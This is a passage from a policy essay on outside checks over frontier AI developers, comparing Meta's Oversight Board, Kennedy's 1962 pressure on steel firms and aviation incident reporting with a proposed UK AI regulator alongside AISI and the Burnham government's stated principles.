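Yoshino and Lemos sit on Meta's Oversight Board, which has several of these protections. Meta created the Board to review what it allows on Facebook and Instagram, and pays for it through an irrevocable trust. The Board can decide whether a particular post stays up, and Meta has bound itself to carry out the decision unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta may reject but must answer publicly within 60 days.

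By July 2026, the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and Yoshino and Lemos report that Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. The Board's staff make this count by examining what Meta has published, and they record separately any changes that Meta claims to have made but hasn't demonstrated. This is better than letting Meta assess its own compliance, but the Board has an interest in looking influential, and "in part" may mean that Meta adopted only the easier parts of a recommendation.

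In January 2023, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence in a video streamed on Facebook. Meta considered the speech newsworthy and left it up. In June, Meta's Oversight Board issued a binding order to remove the video and a non-binding recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts. The suspension would have silenced a head of government with millions of followers, so it would have had far greater consequences for Meta than removing one video.

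Meta has declined other awkward recommendations. After reviewing the programme that gives prominent users' posts extra protection from removal, the Board proposed that Meta publicly label the politicians and business partners who benefit, but Meta refused. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first asking the Board for a policy opinion. The Board complained in April that Meta had acted hastily, but Meta kept the new policy.

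An AI developer could give an outside panel binding power by contract, as Meta did, but it would have more to lose from each decision. Meta handles an enormous number of posts and loses almost nothing by giving way on 200 of them, while a frontier developer releases a few important models a year and could lose billions of dollars from one adverse ruling. The developer might more readily let outsiders decide something narrower, such as whether a safeguard against biological misuse has passed a test agreed in advance.

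### When exhortation works on companies

In *Moral Suasion as an Instrument of Economic Policy* (1966), the economist J. T. Romans examined moral suasion, in which a government urges private companies to act in ways that no statute requires. He thought it could work where the authority deals with few companies and can identify any that refuse, and where a company would lose more by refusing than by complying.

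The American steel industry had met these conditions four years earlier. On April 10, 1962, U.S. Steel raised its prices by $6 a ton, and most of its large rivals followed. President Kennedy denounced the companies on television. His administration opened antitrust inquiries and began moving military orders to companies that had kept their prices down. Inland Steel refused to join the increase, and U.S. Steel withdrew it on April 13.

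Frontier AI easily passes the first part of Romans's test. It has so few leading developers that Andy Burnham could speak to the heads of two on one Saturday in November. According to 10 Downing Street, he asked Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were about the pace, and what governments should do. Two days later, Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay. The call probably didn't cause it, since Downing Street mentions no request for a delay and a company is unlikely to replan a model over a weekend.

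The authority can identify a company that releases a model against advice, but usually not one that quietly keeps training. Cost is the larger obstacle when the advice calls for more than a cheap fix. In 1962, competition helped Kennedy get U.S. Steel to reverse its price increase, because the company would otherwise have lost customers to Inland. Competition has the opposite effect on an AI developer, which loses customers if it holds back a model and its rivals don't.

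Some of those rivals are beyond the authority's reach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, which are cheap to adopt and hard to control afterwards. A British appeal for restraint might persuade Anthropic but have no effect on these developers. Britain also has less to threaten an American company with than Kennedy had. On Romans's conditions, a body like AISI should therefore expect repairs and disclosures, but rarely a long delay.

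### Should AISI have a regulator beside it?

The committee's report, *Guardrails for Growth*, proposes legislation to fill this gap. It would keep AISI as a technical body, separate from the proposed regulator, which could halt training or a release. According to the Society for Computers & Law, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Developers of high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access, and a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

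Rights that coroners, ombudsmen or auditors already have elsewhere would fill several of the ten gaps the committee identified. It wants legal powers of access to models, independent checks on safety claims, compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses, and protection for whistleblowers. Parliament could introduce all of these without creating a power to stop anything. The committee wants that power as well, for cases where AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

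Developers now give AISI prototypes and internal documents voluntarily. Defenders of voluntary arrangements worry that if this material could lead to a ban, lawyers would examine every file first, and tests that now start within days might take weeks to arrange. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading a "delicate path" amid growing calls for regulation, because it keeps Britain in touch with both the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents.

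This is a good argument against turning AISI into a regulator, which the committee doesn't propose. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also opposes that change, but supports making AISI an independent body and passing a narrow AI safety bill. American aviation has separated the two jobs since 1976, when the Federal Aviation Administration handed its confidential incident-reporting scheme to NASA because pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names before it shares what it learns.

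That solution would be hard to apply to AI developers. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among thousands, but a regulator could easily guess which of four or five developers had a particular flaw. Parliament would have to decide what AISI passes on to the regulator. If AISI passed on everything, developers would become more guarded with it. If it kept early findings confidential, the regulator would have to repeat some of the tests before it could act. A reasonable compromise would be for AISI to keep confidential what developers reveal while a model is in development, but give the regulator its results on the version the developer intends to release.

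The objection that a regulator would make developers less willing to give access is weaker than it was a year ago. AISI missed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 even though Britain had no AI regulator, so not having one doesn't guarantee access. Nuclear companies let INPO's inspectors in for decades while a separate regulator had the power to close their plants. But those companies couldn't move their plants abroad, whereas an AI developer might release a model in Britain later or not at all. A British regulator would also struggle to pause training in the United States. The committee accepts that Britain needs an international agreement too, but doesn't want ministers to wait for one before legislating.

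Rosenbacke and colleagues don't count the ability to warn as control. They want outsiders to eventually gain the authority to stop a model, first by contract and then by law, but for now they ask only for publication. Before each important decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. A public summary would name any executive who overrode a serious warning.

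The proposal would make a warning harder to ignore because one person would have to answer for ignoring it. It has the same weakness as the coroners' system. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise this weakness when they write that a record must be able to lead to correction or sanctions. They also found that almost all the fifty older safeguards they examined began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. Banking supervision, for example, began by agreement and later became compulsory. This history supports starting with voluntary measures, but it gives little reason to rely on them alone.

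The British government hasn't committed to a regulator. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne in September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But that month, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that the government had rejected a "kill switch" for AI models in an emergency. Ministers' formal reply to the committee is due, by convention, around January 18, 2027.

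Burnham came closest to an early answer when Byrne questioned him on November 30. He set out four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and AI for good. Byrne told him they echoed the committee's report, and the principles on openness and verification do. Burnham's first principle also requires people to be able to intervene when AI goes wrong, but it doesn't specify which body would intervene or under what power. He plans to chair a new cabinet committee on AI and to seek a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries. WSOC-TV reports that he hopes they will sign it in November 2027.
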